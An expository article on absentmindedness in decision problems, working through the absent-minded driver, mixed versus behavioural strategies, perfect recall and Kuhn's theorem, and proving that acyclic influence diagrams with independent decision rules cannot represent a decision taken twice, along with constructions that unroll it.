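# Absentmindedness in decision problems, and why acyclic influence diagrams cannot represent it directly

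## The absent-minded driver and the terms needed to describe it

In decision theory and game theory, a decision maker is absent-minded if it can face the same decision twice in one run of events and cannot tell, either time, whether it has faced it before. Influence diagrams, a common way of drawing decision problems as variables joined by arrows, cannot represent such a decision directly because their arrows may never form a loop. Absentmindedness can also arise in practice, when developers test AI systems in simulations. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observe in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* that such tests depend on the system being unable to tell the simulation from the real world, so it must also forget whether it has acted in a simulation before.

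The standard example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). A man sits in a bar planning his drive home, which requires taking the highway and leaving it at the second exit. The first exit leads to a disastrous area (payoff 0), and the second leads home (payoff 4). If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night in a motel at the end of the highway (payoff 1). The two exits look alike, and he cannot remember how many he has passed. He knows all this before he sets out. The payoffs are utilities, so he compares uncertain prospects by their expected value.

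### The driver's game tree

Game theorists draw a problem like this as a tree. Each decision node is a point where someone must act, and its branches are the possible actions. The tree can also have chance nodes, whose branches have fixed probabilities. One run of the problem follows one path from the root to an endpoint, and every endpoint has a payoff.

```
first exit [I] ---exit---> 0
      |
   continue
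      |
second exit [I] ---exit---> 4
      |
   continue
      |
      1
```

Both exits carry the label I because they belong to one information set, a set of points in the tree that the player who moves there cannot tell apart. Every point in an information set must offer the same actions, since otherwise the player could work out where he was from his options. The driver's decision must also be the same at both points of I, so he cannot plan to continue at the first exit and leave at the second. He is physically able to take either action at each exit, but he cannot tell which exit he has reached.

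### Three ways of planning the drive

If the driver may not randomise, he has only two plans, called deterministic plans or pure strategies. Always exiting takes him off the highway at the first exit and yields 0. Always continuing takes him to the motel and yields 1. Neither plan gets him home, because that requires continuing at the first exit and exiting at the second.

A player using a mixed strategy randomly draws a complete deterministic plan once, before the run, and follows it throughout. Suppose the driver, while still in the bar, draws "always continue" with probability q and "always exit" otherwise. His expected payoff is q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q, which is at most 1. Whatever the payoffs, a mixed strategy's value is a weighted average of the values of deterministic plans, so it cannot exceed the value of the best plan.

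A behavioural strategy is a rule that draws an action afresh, with fixed probabilities, each time the player reaches an information set. For the driver it amounts to a single number p, the probability of continuing at an exit. He makes an independent draw at each exit he comes to, so the possible runs have these probabilities:

- He exits at once with probability 1 − p, and gets 0.
- He continues and then exits with probability p(1 − p), and gets 4.
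- He continues twice with probability p², and gets 1.

His expected payoff, judged from the bar, is therefore

V(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

The derivative of V(p) is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3. This point is a maximum because the coefficient of p² in V(p) is negative, and the value there is 8/3 − 4/3 = 4/3. Under this rule the driver lands in the disastrous area one time in three, gets home two times in nine, and reaches the motel four times in nine. A fair coin does nearly as well, at 5/4. Rewriting V(p) as 4/3 − 3(p − 2/3)² shows that any p strictly between 1/3 and 1 beats the best deterministic plan.

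The driver has no opponent to keep guessing, but he can still gain by randomizing because getting home requires different actions at two exits he must treat alike. A single draw made in the bar produces the same action at both exits, whereas separate draws at the exits sometimes produce the two actions in the right order. Piccione and Rubinstein prove, following a result they credit to the mathematician John Isbell, that only absentmindedness can create this advantage. Suppose no path passes through a given information set more than once. Then, with the rest of the strategy held fixed, the expected payoff is linear in the probabilities chosen at that set, so the player loses nothing by always taking the action with the largest coefficient. Repeating this step at every information set gives a deterministic plan at least as good as the original random rule. The step fails in the driver's problem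 because one path passes through the same information set twice, so the expected payoff contains a p² term and is not linear in p.

*A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan, 2020) gives the smallest illustration, a one-player game with a single information set that the player meets twice. The player receives a reward of 1 only for taking one particular action first and the other second. Every deterministic plan yields 0, but a player who chooses the first of these actions with probability x at each meeting has an expected reward of x(1 − x), which reaches 1/4 at x = 1/2.

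Absentmindedness makes such a gain possible but does not guarantee it. If the driver's last two payoffs are swapped, so that the motel is worth 4 and the second exit 1, his expected payoff becomes p + 3p², and he should always keep driving.

### Perfect recall

A player has perfect recall if it always remembers everything it has observed and done. Piccione and Rubinstein define the player's experience at a point of the tree as the sequence of information sets it has reached and actions it has taken on the way there, including the current information set. Perfect recall holds when any two points in the same information set have the same experience. The driver's experience is (I) at the first exit and (I, continue, I) at the second. These sequences differ although the two exits are in the same information set, so he has imperfect recall.

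Perfect recall is weaker than perfect information, which requires a player to know exactly where they are in the tree. A poker player who remembers every card she has held and every bet she has made has perfect recall but does not know her opponent's hand.

Under perfect recall, it makes no difference whether a player randomises once beforehand or afresh at each decision. For every mixed strategy there is a behavioural strategy that produces the same probabilities of outcomes, and vice versa. This is Kuhn's theorem, which Harold Kuhn published in 1953. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2021) extends it to continuous ranges of actions and proves a converse, that the equivalence requires perfect recall. The equivalence fails for the driver, who lacks perfect recall. His behavioural strategy with p = 2/3 gets him home two times in nine,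 while no mixed strategy ever gets him home.

### Ignorance, forgetfulness and absentmindedness

Information sets with several points are common, and most have nothing to do with absentmindedness. One example is the information set of a player who must guess the result of a coin toss she has not seen.

```
chance ---heads---> guess [G] ---"heads"---> 1
   |                    |
   |                    +-------"tails"---> 0
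   |
   +------tails---> guess [G] ---"heads"---> 0
                        |
                        +-------"tails"---> 1
```

G contains two points on different branches of the coin toss, so any single run passes through only one of them. The player never knew how the coin landed, so she has forgotten nothing, and her experience is the same at both points. Her ignorance of the toss is compatible with perfect recall.

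A player is forgetful if they no longer remember an earlier observation, or the outcome of an earlier choice, but still know which decision they are making. For example, someone might put a key in the left or the right drawer and, a month later, have forgotten which one they chose and have time to search only one.

```
hide [H] ---left---> search [S] ---left----> 1
   |                     |
   |                     +--------right---> 0
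   |
   +-------right---> search [S] ---left----> 0
                         |
                         +--------right---> 1
```

When he searches, he no longer remembers where he put the key. His experience is H, left, S at the upper point of S and H, right, S at the lower point, so he does not have perfect recall. He still knows that he is searching and that he has already hidden the key. Here too, the two points of S lie on different branches, so no run passes through both.

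The equivalence between mixed and behavioural strategies also fails in the key example, but in the opposite direction from the driver's case, since here a mixed strategy can do better. With a mixed strategy, the owner can choose "hide left, search left" or "hide right, search right" with equal probability, so he always finds the key while a thief remains uncertain which drawer holds it. With a behavioural strategy, he randomises separately at each decision. If he hides the key by a fair coin toss, he then finds it half the time however he searches, because his search is independent of where he hid it. When there is no thief, he doesn't need to randomise, since he can always find the key by using the left drawer every time.

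A player can also forget something he observed. In one of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, the decision maker learns the result of a chance move and then chooses an action. If he reaches a later decision, he has forgotten the result. Gimbert and colleagues call this signal loss. They use the term A-loss recall for cases where a player remembers everything up to some point and forgets only which action she took after it. Their definitions of both terms exclude absentmindedness.

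Absentmindedness is the case in which one path through the tree meets the same information set more than once. In the driver's tree the second exit lies downstream of the first, and a run in which he continues passes through both. He has lost the fact that he has already made this choice, and with it the count of how many choices he has made. To test a tree for absentmindedness, one takes the points of each information set in pairs and asks whether one of them lies on the way to the other. If none does, the set is harmless in the sense that matters for what follows: however many points it has, the player takes that decision at most once in a run, and a single random draw settles it. (Forgetfulness can raise difficulties of other kinds.)

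One information set can contain both sorts of pair. Piccione and Rubinstein describe a problem in which chance first picks one of two branches. The decision maker acts once on one branch and may act twice on the other, and all three points look the same to him. His uncertainty about which branch chance picked is ordinary ignorance, but the problem still involves absentmindedness because two of the points follow each other on the longer branch.

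### What a step counter would change

Suppose the car has a counter that shows 1 at the first exit and 2 at the second, and the driver reads it before he acts. The information set I then splits into two sets with one point each. He can plan to continue at 1 and exit at 2, which takes him home for certain and yields 4. Judged from the bar, the counter raises his expected payoff by 4 − 4/3 = 8/3. A counter that goes up with every decision removes absentmindedness from any tree, because it never shows the same number at two points on one path. It need not restore perfect recall, because the owner of the key could know that he is at step 2 without knowing which drawer he used at step 1.

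The counter has to be reliable. Suppose that with probability ε it sticks, and still shows 1 at the second exit. The information set "the counter shows 1" then contains the first exit and, further along the same path, the second exit with a stuck counter, so by the definition the driver is still absent-minded. How much this matters is a separate question. Let him exit whenever he sees 2 and continue with probability p whenever he sees 1. His expected payoff is

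p[(1 − ε) × 4 + ε(4(1 − p) + p)] = 4p − 3εp².

With ε = 1 this is the original problem, but for any ε up to 2/3 the best choice is p = 1, which gives a value of 4 − 3ε. If the counter sticks half the time, for example, he has no reason to randomise and his expected payoff is 2.5. A small amount of absentmindedness can therefore reduce the expected payoff only slightly, even though the tree still has the structure that causes the difficulty.

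Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the decision maker cannot use such aids, or any other external device, to keep track of information he would otherwise lose. They do not consider the value of additional memory. They also note that a failure of memory is only one possible cause of absentmindedness. A driver who remembers every intersection perfectly might still fail to infer that he is at the seventeenth. A counter would help him only if he could interpret its reading correctly.

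### Where the idea came from

Several of these terms go back to Kuhn's 1953 paper on extensive games, which are games described by trees. Piccione and Rubinstein credit him with the distinction between perfect and imperfect recall, and Thompson, in *Behavior Strategies in Finite Games*, credits him with the notion of a behavioural strategy. But Kuhn's definition of an information set, as Heymann and colleagues report it, required that no two of its points lie on the same play of the game, so the driver's tree would not have counted as a game. Piccione and Rubinstein say that Isbell showed in 1957 that behavioural strategies can be strictly better only under absentmindedness. If so, he must have used a wider definition. They also attribute to him a reading of imperfect recall that involves no memory loss. In this reading, the decision maker is an organisation whose many agents share the same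 interests and act at different moments. It gives them the same instructions, either to keep the instructions simple or because the agents cannot communicate well.

Piccione and Rubinstein named absentmindedness, explicitly allowed it in their formal model, and illustrated it with the story of the driver. They called the story a paradox because the driver seems to have reason to change his plan once he reaches an exit. Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, considered the example valuable but denied that it contains any paradox. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), their reply to this and other responses, Piccione and Rubinstein remark that the driver received most of the attention although he had not been the centre of their original paper. The reply also records the economist Itzhak Gilboa's view that one can and should formulate every decision problem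 so that no path meets an information set twice. This would restore Kuhn's restriction as a rule of good modelling. Piccione and Rubinstein were not persuaded, and the current definition in Tewolde and colleagues follows them in allowing absentmindedness.

### Influence diagrams and decision rules

A tree lists every possible course of events separately, so it grows quickly as decisions and chance events accumulate. An influence diagram describes the same kind of problem more compactly, as a directed acyclic graph of chance, decision and utility variables. "Directed" means that the links are arrows, and "acyclic" means that following the arrows from a variable never leads back to it. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. A chance variable's parents are the variables its probabilities depend on, and a utility variable's parents are those the payoff depends on. Arrows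 into a decision instead show what the decision maker knows when taking it, so the decision's parents are called observed parents.

Consider a driver with an ordinary memory and only one exit ahead of him. The road beyond the exit is open with probability 0.7 and closed with probability 0.3. Call this chance variable R, and call the decision to exit or continue D. Exiting is worth 4 if the road is open and 0 if it is closed, and continuing is worth 1 either way. Both R and D have arrows into the utility U. If a sign before the exit shows whether the road is open, there is also an arrow from R to D:

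```
R ----> D
|       |
+-> U <-+
```

A decision rule gives the probabilities of the actions at one decision variable, for each combination of values it observes. Here it consists of two numbers, the probability of exiting when the sign shows "open" and the probability of exiting when it shows "closed". If we write π(d | r) for the probability of action d when R has the value r, the expected payoff is

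Σ P(r) π(d | r) U(r, d), summed over all values of r and d.

The best rule is to exit if the road is open and continue if it is closed, with an expected payoff of 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1. If we remove the sign, we also remove the arrow from R to D, and the decision rule becomes a single number, the probability of exiting. The driver's best option is then to always exit, with an expected payoff of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8.

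Without the sign, the tree for this problem has a chance move followed by two decision points in one information set, like the tree for the unseen coin. In general, all points at which the player takes the same decision after observing the same values form one information set, and the decision rule assigns the same probabilities to the actions at each of them. A behavioural policy, the counterpart of a behavioural strategy, consists of one decision rule for each decision variable.

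Influence diagrams can therefore express ignorance by the absence of an arrow, and they can express forgetfulness in the same way. For the lost key one draws a variable for hiding and another for searching, each with an arrow into the utility, and leaves out the arrow from hiding to searching. (Many textbooks add a convention that the decision maker remembers all earlier observations and choices, and under that convention the missing arrow would be implied. The lost key requires reading the diagram literally.)

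In all of these diagrams, each variable takes exactly one value per run. For example, the road is open or closed, and the driver exits or continues. On the run that takes the absent-minded driver home, he continues and then exits, following the same rule both times, but a single variable D can record only one of those actions.

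## Why an acyclic diagram cannot hold one decision that is taken twice

Game trees and influence diagrams describe the same kinds of problem, and step-by-step procedures can turn either into the other. These procedures make it possible to prove that the driver's problem has no direct counterpart among influence diagrams. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2021) gives both procedures in full, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) repeats them with small changes. Both papers use multi-agent influence diagrams (MAIDs), in which the decisions and utilities belong to several agents. The driver's problem has only one agent, and a MAID with one agent is an ordinary influence diagram.

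### From a diagram to a tree

Since every variable takes one value per run, the probability of a complete run, once each decision has a rule, is a product with one factor for each variable:

P(run) = ∏ P(v | values of V's parents),

where V ranges over all the variables and v is the value that V takes in that run. For a decision, the factor is its decision rule. Because the arrows never form a loop, one can always list the variables so that each comes after its parents, and then simulate a run by drawing one value at a time from the top of the list.

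The conversion to a tree works through the same list. It builds on a method by Daphne Koller and Brian Milch, who introduced MAIDs, and has four steps:

1. List the chance and decision variables so that each comes after its parents.
2. Put the first variable at the root, with one branch for each of its values. At the end of every branch, put a point for the second variable, and continue down the list. Each path from the root to an endpoint then splits exactly once on each variable.
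3. Label each point with the values on the path that leads to it. The labels determine the probabilities at chance points and the payoffs at endpoints.
4. Put two decision points in the same information set if they belong to the same decision variable and their labels agree on everything that variable observes. Otherwise keep them apart.

In the lost key example, the diagram has no arrow from hiding (H) to searching (S). If H comes first in the list, the root splits into "left" and "right", and each branch splits again on S. The two S points are labelled "H = left" and "H = right". S observes nothing, so these labels cannot differ on an observed value, and both points go into one information set. This gives the tree drawn earlier. With an arrow from H to S, the labels would differ on an observed value, and each point would be in its own information set.

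Suppose a path in a tree built this way met the same information set twice, at a point Y and again at a later point Z. By step 4, Y and Z both split on the same decision variable. By step 2, a path splits on that variable only once, so Y and Z are the same point, which contradicts the assumption that Z comes later. Therefore, no tree that comes from an influence diagram can contain absentmindedness. Many diagrams allow several lists in step 1, which can produce different trees, but the argument covers them all because every list names each variable once.

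Hammond and colleagues also allow deleting branches with probability zero and leaving out chance variables that no decision observes, since the smaller tree is enough for finding the best policies. Neither shortcut adds a second split on any variable.

The proof allows one variable to correspond to many points of a tree. In an example that both papers use, a worker who is either hard-working or lazy decides whether to go to university, and a firm's automated system then decides whether to offer a job. The system sees the worker's education but not their temperament. Its decision is one variable in the diagram and four points in the tree, which form two information sets. This is consistent with the proof because, as with the unseen coin, the points lie on different branches.

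Some of the driver's runs are shorter than others, but this does not cause the difficulty either. Every variable in a diagram takes a value in every run, even a decision that the player never reaches, but the payoff need not depend on that value. If the driver had a reliable counter, for example, one could draw two decisions, D₁ and D₂, and set the payoff to 0 whenever D₁ is "exit", whatever D₂ is. Such diagrams are clumsy, and Hammond and colleagues concede that trees sometimes suit asymmetric problems better, but the diagrams still give the correct expected payoffs.

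### From a tree to a diagram

The opposite conversion starts with the tree as a graph. It merges all the points of each information set into a single decision variable and turns the endpoints into utility variables. Next, it draws an arrow into each variable from everything upstream of it. For decision variables, it then deletes every arrow from a variable whose value the player cannot infer. The player can infer a value only if it is the same on every path into the information set.

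A further round of merging makes the diagram compact. In another example from the 2021 paper, two autonomous taxis choose in turn whether to stop at an expensive or a cheap hotel, and the second taxi sees where the first has stopped. The tree has two information sets for the second taxi, one for each hotel the first might have chosen. Both concern the same choice, so a modeller would normally merge them into one variable, with an arrow from the first taxi's decision.

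Hammond and colleagues call a group of this kind an intervention set. It consists either of chance points or of information sets belonging to one player, and represents a single real-world variable. Their 2021 and 2023 definitions both forbid any path from passing through the set more than once. The 2021 definition also requires every member to have the same number of branches, and the player to have the same kind of knowledge about earlier events at each information set in the group. The 2023 definition also allows groups of endpoints, and replaces the condition about knowledge with a requirement that all paths to the members pass through the same earlier intervention sets.

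The tree does not show which points represent the same real-world variable, so the modeller has to supply that knowledge. Without it, each chance point and each information set forms its own intervention set. Even this cautious default fails for the driver, because the path to the motel passes through his information set I twice, which breaks the rule. Dividing I into two information sets would satisfy the rule, but then the driver would know which exit he had reached.

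The 2021 paper explicitly assumes that the tree contains no absentmindedness before setting out this procedure. The 2023 paper says the procedure converts every tree, but its definition of an intervention set still excludes the driver's.

Suppose we ignore the rule and apply the procedure anyway. The graph starts with an arrow from the first exit to the second. Merging the exits into one variable D turns that arrow into a loop from D to itself. The procedure then deletes the loop because the driver cannot infer his earlier action. If he is at the second exit, he has already continued once, but if he is at the first, he has not yet acted. This leaves a single arrow from D to the utility U, which must have a payoff for each value of D. These payoffs have to come from the three endpoints of the tree.

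| Endpoint | Payoff | Actions on the path | Value that D would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disastrous area | 0 | exit | exit |
| Home | 4 | continue, exit | continue and exit |
| Motel | 1 | continue, continue | continue |

This table of payoffs has no row for the route home, because D cannot be both "continue" and "exit" in one run. U is 0 if D is "exit" and 1 if D is "continue". A driver who continues with probability p therefore has an expected payoff of (1 − p) × 0 + p × 1 = p, which is at most 1. The mixed strategy has the same value. The one-variable diagram correctly represents a driver who draws once in the bar, but not one who draws afresh at each exit.

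### Giving the diagram more room

An obvious response is to draw two decision variables, D₁ for the first exit and D₂ for the second, and to leave out the arrow between them because the driver remembers nothing. If he continues with probability p₁ at D₁ and p₂ at D₂, his expected payoff is

4p₁(1 − p₂) + p₁p₂ = 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂.

He can now choose p₁ = 1 and p₂ = 0, which takes him home every time and yields 4. Because of the missing arrow, he does not know what he did at D₁, but he still knows which decision he is taking. Step 4 of the conversion never puts points that belong to different decision variables in the same information set, so anyone who acts in an ordinary influence diagram always knows which variable they are deciding. Leaving out arrows can therefore represent forgetfulness but not absentmindedness.

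We could instead keep one variable and give it a value for each complete drive: "exit", "continue then exit" and "continue twice". The payoff table then includes the route home. But a decision rule can assign any probabilities to these values, so the driver can choose "continue then exit" with certainty and again get a payoff of 4. The real driver can only produce the probabilities 1 − p, p(1 − p) and p² for some p, and the definition of a decision rule cannot impose that restriction.

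The best expected payoff is thus 1 with a single two-valued decision and 4 with either of the larger versions, whereas the correct figure is 4/3. The small diagram prevents the driver from acting differently at the two exits, and the larger ones let him coordinate his actions in a way that the problem rules out.

### The algebraic argument

These attempts all fail. The shape of the expected payoff means that no diagram in which each decision has its own independent rule can behave like the driver's problem, even with extra chance variables.

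Pick one decision D and hold every other rule fixed. If o stands for the values that D observes and d for the action, the expected payoff is

EU = Σ P(o) π(d | o) E[U | d, o], summed over all o and d.

The rule π appears once in each term, and the other factors do not depend on it. Hammond and colleagues explain why in a proof about which rules are relevant to one another. The variables that D observes come before D in the list, so D's rule cannot affect the probability of o. Once o and d are given, the payoff does not depend on which rule produced d. The expected payoff is therefore linear in the probabilities π(d | o). As in the earlier argument for trees, one can then make the rules deterministic one at a time without lowering the expected payoff.

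Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, state the result for several agents. Whatever fixed policies the others follow, an agent who is not absent-minded has a deterministic policy that does at least as well as any given behavioural policy. (Randomising may still be useful against opponents who adjust to what the agent does, since their policies are then not fixed.)

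The lost key again makes a convenient test, because it involves imperfect recall without absentmindedness. Let the owner hide the key on the left with probability a and search on the left with probability b. He finds it with probability

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b).

When a = 0.6 and b = 0.5, his chance of finding the key is 0.5. With a fixed at 0.6, the chance is 0.4 + 0.2b, so he should always search on the left (b = 1), which raises it to 0.6. With b fixed at 1, the chance is a, so he should always hide the key on the left (a = 1), and he then finds it every time. The formula contains the product ab, so it is not linear in the two rules jointly, but the argument only requires it to be linear in each rule while the other is fixed.

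The argument fails for the absent-minded driver at its first step. The two-variable formula 4p₁ − 3p₁p₂ equals 4/3 at p₁ = p₂ = 2/3. Lowering p₂ to 0 while holding p₁ at 2/3 raises the value to 8/3, and then raising p₁ to 1 brings it to 4. The driver cannot make the first change because he has only one rule, so changing p₂ also changes p₁. Setting both variables equal to p gives his actual payoff, 4p − 3p², which is quadratic in his single rule.

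No diagram with independent rules can match the driver's tree, where a match means that the diagram's deterministic policies correspond to his deterministic plans, its random policies correspond to his random ones, and all the expected payoffs agree. If a diagram did match, some policy in it would be worth 4/3, so by linearity some deterministic policy would be worth at least 4/3. But the driver's deterministic plans are worth only 0 and 1.

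The algebraic test detects absentmindedness only when randomising does better than every deterministic plan. In the earlier variant where the motel is worth 4 and the second exit 1, the driver's expected payoff is p + 3p², whereas the one-variable diagram gives 4p. Both formulas reach their maximum of 4 at p = 1, so the diagram gives the right plan and the right value for it. However, it overstates the payoff for every p strictly between 0 and 1, giving 2 instead of 1.25 at p = 1/2, for instance. A modeller who looked only at the best plan would miss this error, but it matters for predicting how an imperfect driver fares. The structural proof covers this case too, because it depends on the layout of the tree and not on the payoffs.

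### A loop from the decision to itself

The definition of an influence diagram forbids a loop from D back to D, like the one that merging the two exits briefly produced. One could ask whether the definition is needlessly strict, since a loop might seem the natural way to draw a decision that is taken twice.

If the diagram allowed a cycle through D, its variables could no longer be listed in order, because each variable has to come after its parents and D cannot come after itself. There would then be no order in which to simulate a run or build a tree.

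The product formula fails as well. The factor for D would be π(d | d), the probability of an action given that same action. D has only two possible values, so π(continue | continue) and π(exit | exit) should add up to 1. But they add up to 2 under the rule "do whatever D does" and to 0 under the rule "do the opposite of D". The total is 1 only if the rule ignores the loop, so that the probability of continuing is the same whatever value the loop supplies. D is then "continue" with probability p and "exit" otherwise, and the driver is back to a single draw with a payoff of at most 1.

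The loop would also misrepresent what the driver knows. An arrow into a decision shows what he knows when he makes it, so a loop would mean that he sees his present action before choosing it. The driver actually sees neither that action nor any earlier one when he chooses.

Some kinds of causal model permit loops, and Hammond and colleagues mention several. A typical one treats the arrows as equations that must all hold at once. It can have more than one solution, but each solution assigns one value to each variable. This suits quantities that settle into balance with each other, such as a price and the amount people buy at it. The driver's two actions happen one after the other, and they differ if he gets home, so one variable cannot hold both. Reading the loop as running from the first occasion to the second already treats the decision as two variables, which might as well be drawn separately.

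### What can still be represented

The result applies to diagrams that represent the repeated decision directly, either as one ordinary decision variable or as several variables with independent rules. It does not rule out representing the problem with additional structure, and the literature offers two ways to do this. In an appendix to their 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues keep one decision variable for the driver's rule and add a chance variable for the action at each exit. The claim in the paper's main text that its conversion covers absent-minded players depends on these added variables. Fox and colleagues instead draw a decision variable for each exit and require both to use the same rule.

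An acyclic diagram cannot represent the absentminded driver if every decision variable must have its own rule. Acyclicity alone is not an obstacle, because neither construction needs a loop among the events of a run. Fox and colleagues remark in a footnote that earlier work on influence diagrams, which had not modelled absentmindedness, implicitly assumed a separate rule for each decision variable.

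## How to unroll a repeated decision, and what each way of doing it changes

Unrolling replaces one repeated decision with a separate variable for each occasion on which the agent takes it. The driver reaches at most two exits, so two variables are enough. Deciding how to link them is harder. With the same road and payoffs, the best expected payoff is 1, 4/3, 2 or 4, depending on the construction. The correct value is 4/3 for a driver who cannot tell the exits apart and randomizes independently at each.

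### Two decisions with free rules

The simplest construction, from the previous section, has a decision D₁ for the first exit, a decision D₂ for the second and no arrow between them. Each decision has its own rule, so the driver can get home every time and earn 4. He is forgetful but not absent-minded, and forgetting does not lower his payoff because he can only reach the second exit by continuing at the first.

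Free rules are correct when the exits look different or the car has a reliable exit counter. When the exits are identical, free rules overstate what the driver can achieve, and the error can grow with the number of exits. Suppose home is worth 4 and lies at the fifth of many identical exits, and every other destination is worth 0. With free rules the driver gets 4. With one rule for all exits, he continues with probability p at each one. To get home he must continue four times and then exit, so his expected payoff is 4p⁴(1 − p). This is highest at p = 4/5, where it is about 0.33, so free rules overstate his expected payoff by a factor of about 12.

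### A policy variable with a chance variable for each exit

In the appendix to their 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues keep a single decision variable D for the driver's policy and add chance variables X₁ and X₂ for what he does at the two exits:

```
D ----> X1 ----> U
|       |        ^
|       v        |
+-----> X2 ------+
```

The policy affects both exits through the arrows from D. The appendix also requires an arrow from one occasion to another whenever a path through the tree meets them in that order, so there is an arrow from X₁ to X₂. This arrow lets X₂ take a null value when the driver has already left the highway. It does not mean that he remembers passing the first exit, because X₂ is a chance variable and only arrows into decisions show what he knows.

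The appendix does not spell out which values D takes, and the result depends on them. Let the values be probabilities of continuing. Once the driver has chosen D = p, X₁ is "continue" with probability p. If he does continue, X₂ is "continue" with probability p in a separate draw. The expected payoff is then 4p − 3p², as it should be. With four values of D to choose from, the results are:

| D = p | Disastrous area (0) | Home (4) | Motel (1) | Expected payoff |
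|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/9 | 1/9 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 | 4/9 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The driver picks D = 2/3, and randomising over D itself would lower his expected payoff. If he tossed a coin between D = 1/3 and D = 1, he would still continue with probability 2/3 on average, but his expected payoff would be 1, the average of the payoffs in those two rows.

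This construction is an ordinary influence diagram, but it is consistent with the earlier proof that no diagram with independent rules can match the driver's tree. That proof paired deterministic policies in the diagram with deterministic plans in the tree, whereas here the deterministic policy D = 2/3 stands for a random strategy. The expected payoff is still linear in the probabilities with which the driver picks values of D, and the p² term comes from the two chance variables.

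If the values of D are the actions themselves and both exits copy D, the result is equivalent to the single draw of a mixed strategy, which is worth at most 1. Only the version with probabilities fits the example from Hammond and colleagues, because they say that the player may continue at the first junction and exit at the second, which copying rules out. The wording of the appendix could still suggest copying, since it describes D as a decision node that represents the behavioural strategy "with a decision rule", and a decision rule normally gives the probabilities of D's own values.

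Their definition of a diagram requires every variable to have finitely many values, so D can range over a grid of probabilities but not over the whole interval from 0 to 1. This hardly matters for the driver, whose best choice on a grid with steps of 0.1 is 0.7, which is worth 1.33. D needs many more values when the repeated decision comes with observations, because each value must then be a complete rule that assigns a probability to every possible observation. If the agent can observe any of five values, and the modeller allows eleven probabilities for each, D needs 11⁵ = 161,051 values. The observations should have arrows into X₁ and X₂. An arrow from an observation into D would mean that the agent sees the observation before choosing the policy, and if the observation depended on the first action, the arrow would also complete a cycle.

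Another limitation is that the diagram has no decision that changes the driver's action at only one exit, since any change to D affects both. A driver at an exit might ask what would happen if he did something different just this once and kept to his policy at the other exit. An analyst can force X₁ to be "exit" from outside, as an experimenter might, but X₁ is a chance variable and the driver does not choose its value. This limitation doesn't affect planning in the bar, but judging a choice at the exit requires a diagram in which each action is still a decision.

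### Two decisions that share one rule

Fox and colleagues return to the two decisions D₁ and D₂ and add the missing restriction in the mechanised graph, where every variable has an extra parent representing the rule or distribution that governs it. When the rules can be chosen independently, each decision has its own rule node. For the absent-minded driver, they draw a single rule node Π with arrows to both decisions.

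```
free rules:     Π1 ---> D1 ----> U
                                 ^
                Π2 ---> D2 ------+

shared rule:    Π ----> D1 ----> U
                |                ^
                +-----> D2 ------+
```

(The full graphs also have a node for the payoff table, and arrows into the rule nodes from anything that bears on the best choice of rule.)

Each arrow from Π stands for an independent draw from the same distribution. The expected payoff is therefore again 4p − 3p², and the best rule is p = 2/3, which gives an expected payoff of 4/3.

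Without the rule nodes, the two drawings would be identical. Fox and colleagues illustrate this with two games in which a player called Bob moves twice. In the first, forgetful Bob submits a move in advance and has to confirm it on the day of the game, when he no longer remembers what he submitted. In the second, absent-minded Bob sees a coin lying heads up and cannot remember whether he has already decided about turning it over. The ordinary diagrams of the two games have the same variables and arrows, but with rule nodes added, the first has one for each decision and the second has one for both.

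Two decisions can share a rule only if they offer the same actions and the variables they observe have the same combinations of possible values. A decision rule is in effect a table with a row for each combination of observed values and a column for each action, so decisions that need different rows or columns cannot use the same table. If D₂ had an arrow from D₁, for example, its table would need rows for "continued" and "exited", which the table for D₁ lacks. Under perfect recall, an agent's later decisions always observe more than its earlier ones, so no two of its decisions can share a rule.

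Two decisions that meet these conditions need not share a rule. In the lost key example, hiding and searching meet them, but the owner knows which he is doing, so each decision should have its own rule. The modeller has to know whether the agent can tell the occasions apart, because the variables alone do not determine this.

Because D₁ and D₂ are still decisions, we can change the rule at one exit and hold the other fixed by cutting the arrow from Π to the decision we want to change. With p = 2/3 at the other exit, always continuing at the first is worth 4 − 3 × 2/3 = 2, and always leaving at the second is worth 8/3, as found earlier. The driver cannot plan either change because he never knows which exit he is at, but the graph gives the value of each change a clear definition.

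### What the graph definition of absentmindedness counts

Fox and colleagues define absentmindedness without a tree, by calling an agent absent-minded if one of its rule nodes has arrows to more than one decision. This gives the expected answer for the driver and Bob, but it does not always agree with the tree definition, under which an agent is absent-minded if a path meets one information set twice.

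Suppose the driver has his reliable counter again, and both decisions share a rule that takes the counter's reading as input. The reading could in principle be 1 or 2 at either decision, so the matching conditions hold, but it is always 1 at D₁ and always 2 at D₂. The driver therefore uses the rule's row for 1 at the first exit and its row for 2 at the second. He can fill in each row as he likes, so he gets home every time and earns 4. No information set recurs, yet he is absent-minded by the graph definition because Π has two arrows.

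The same thing happens in Markov games, an application that Fox and colleagues discuss. The players move through a series of states, and each player often follows one rule that depends only on the current state, not on the time or history. Fox and colleagues conclude that such players are absent-minded, since all their decisions share a rule. That is right if a state can come up twice. In noughts and crosses, though, every move adds a mark to the board, so no position recurs within a game. A player who follows one fixed rule for all positions therefore never faces the same information set twice.

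The term is defined this broadly because a graph shows which variables depend on which, but not the actual probabilities. Fox and colleagues prove that whenever two decisions share a rule and both can affect the agent's payoff, one can choose probabilities and payoffs that make randomising strictly better than every deterministic policy. They pick a run in which the agent observes the same values at both decisions but takes different actions, and set the payoff to 1 for that run and 0 for all others. A deterministic rule cannot produce this run, because it gives the same action whenever the observations are the same. The graph definition therefore identifies structures in which absentmindedness can arise, even though it does not arise with a counter that never fails.

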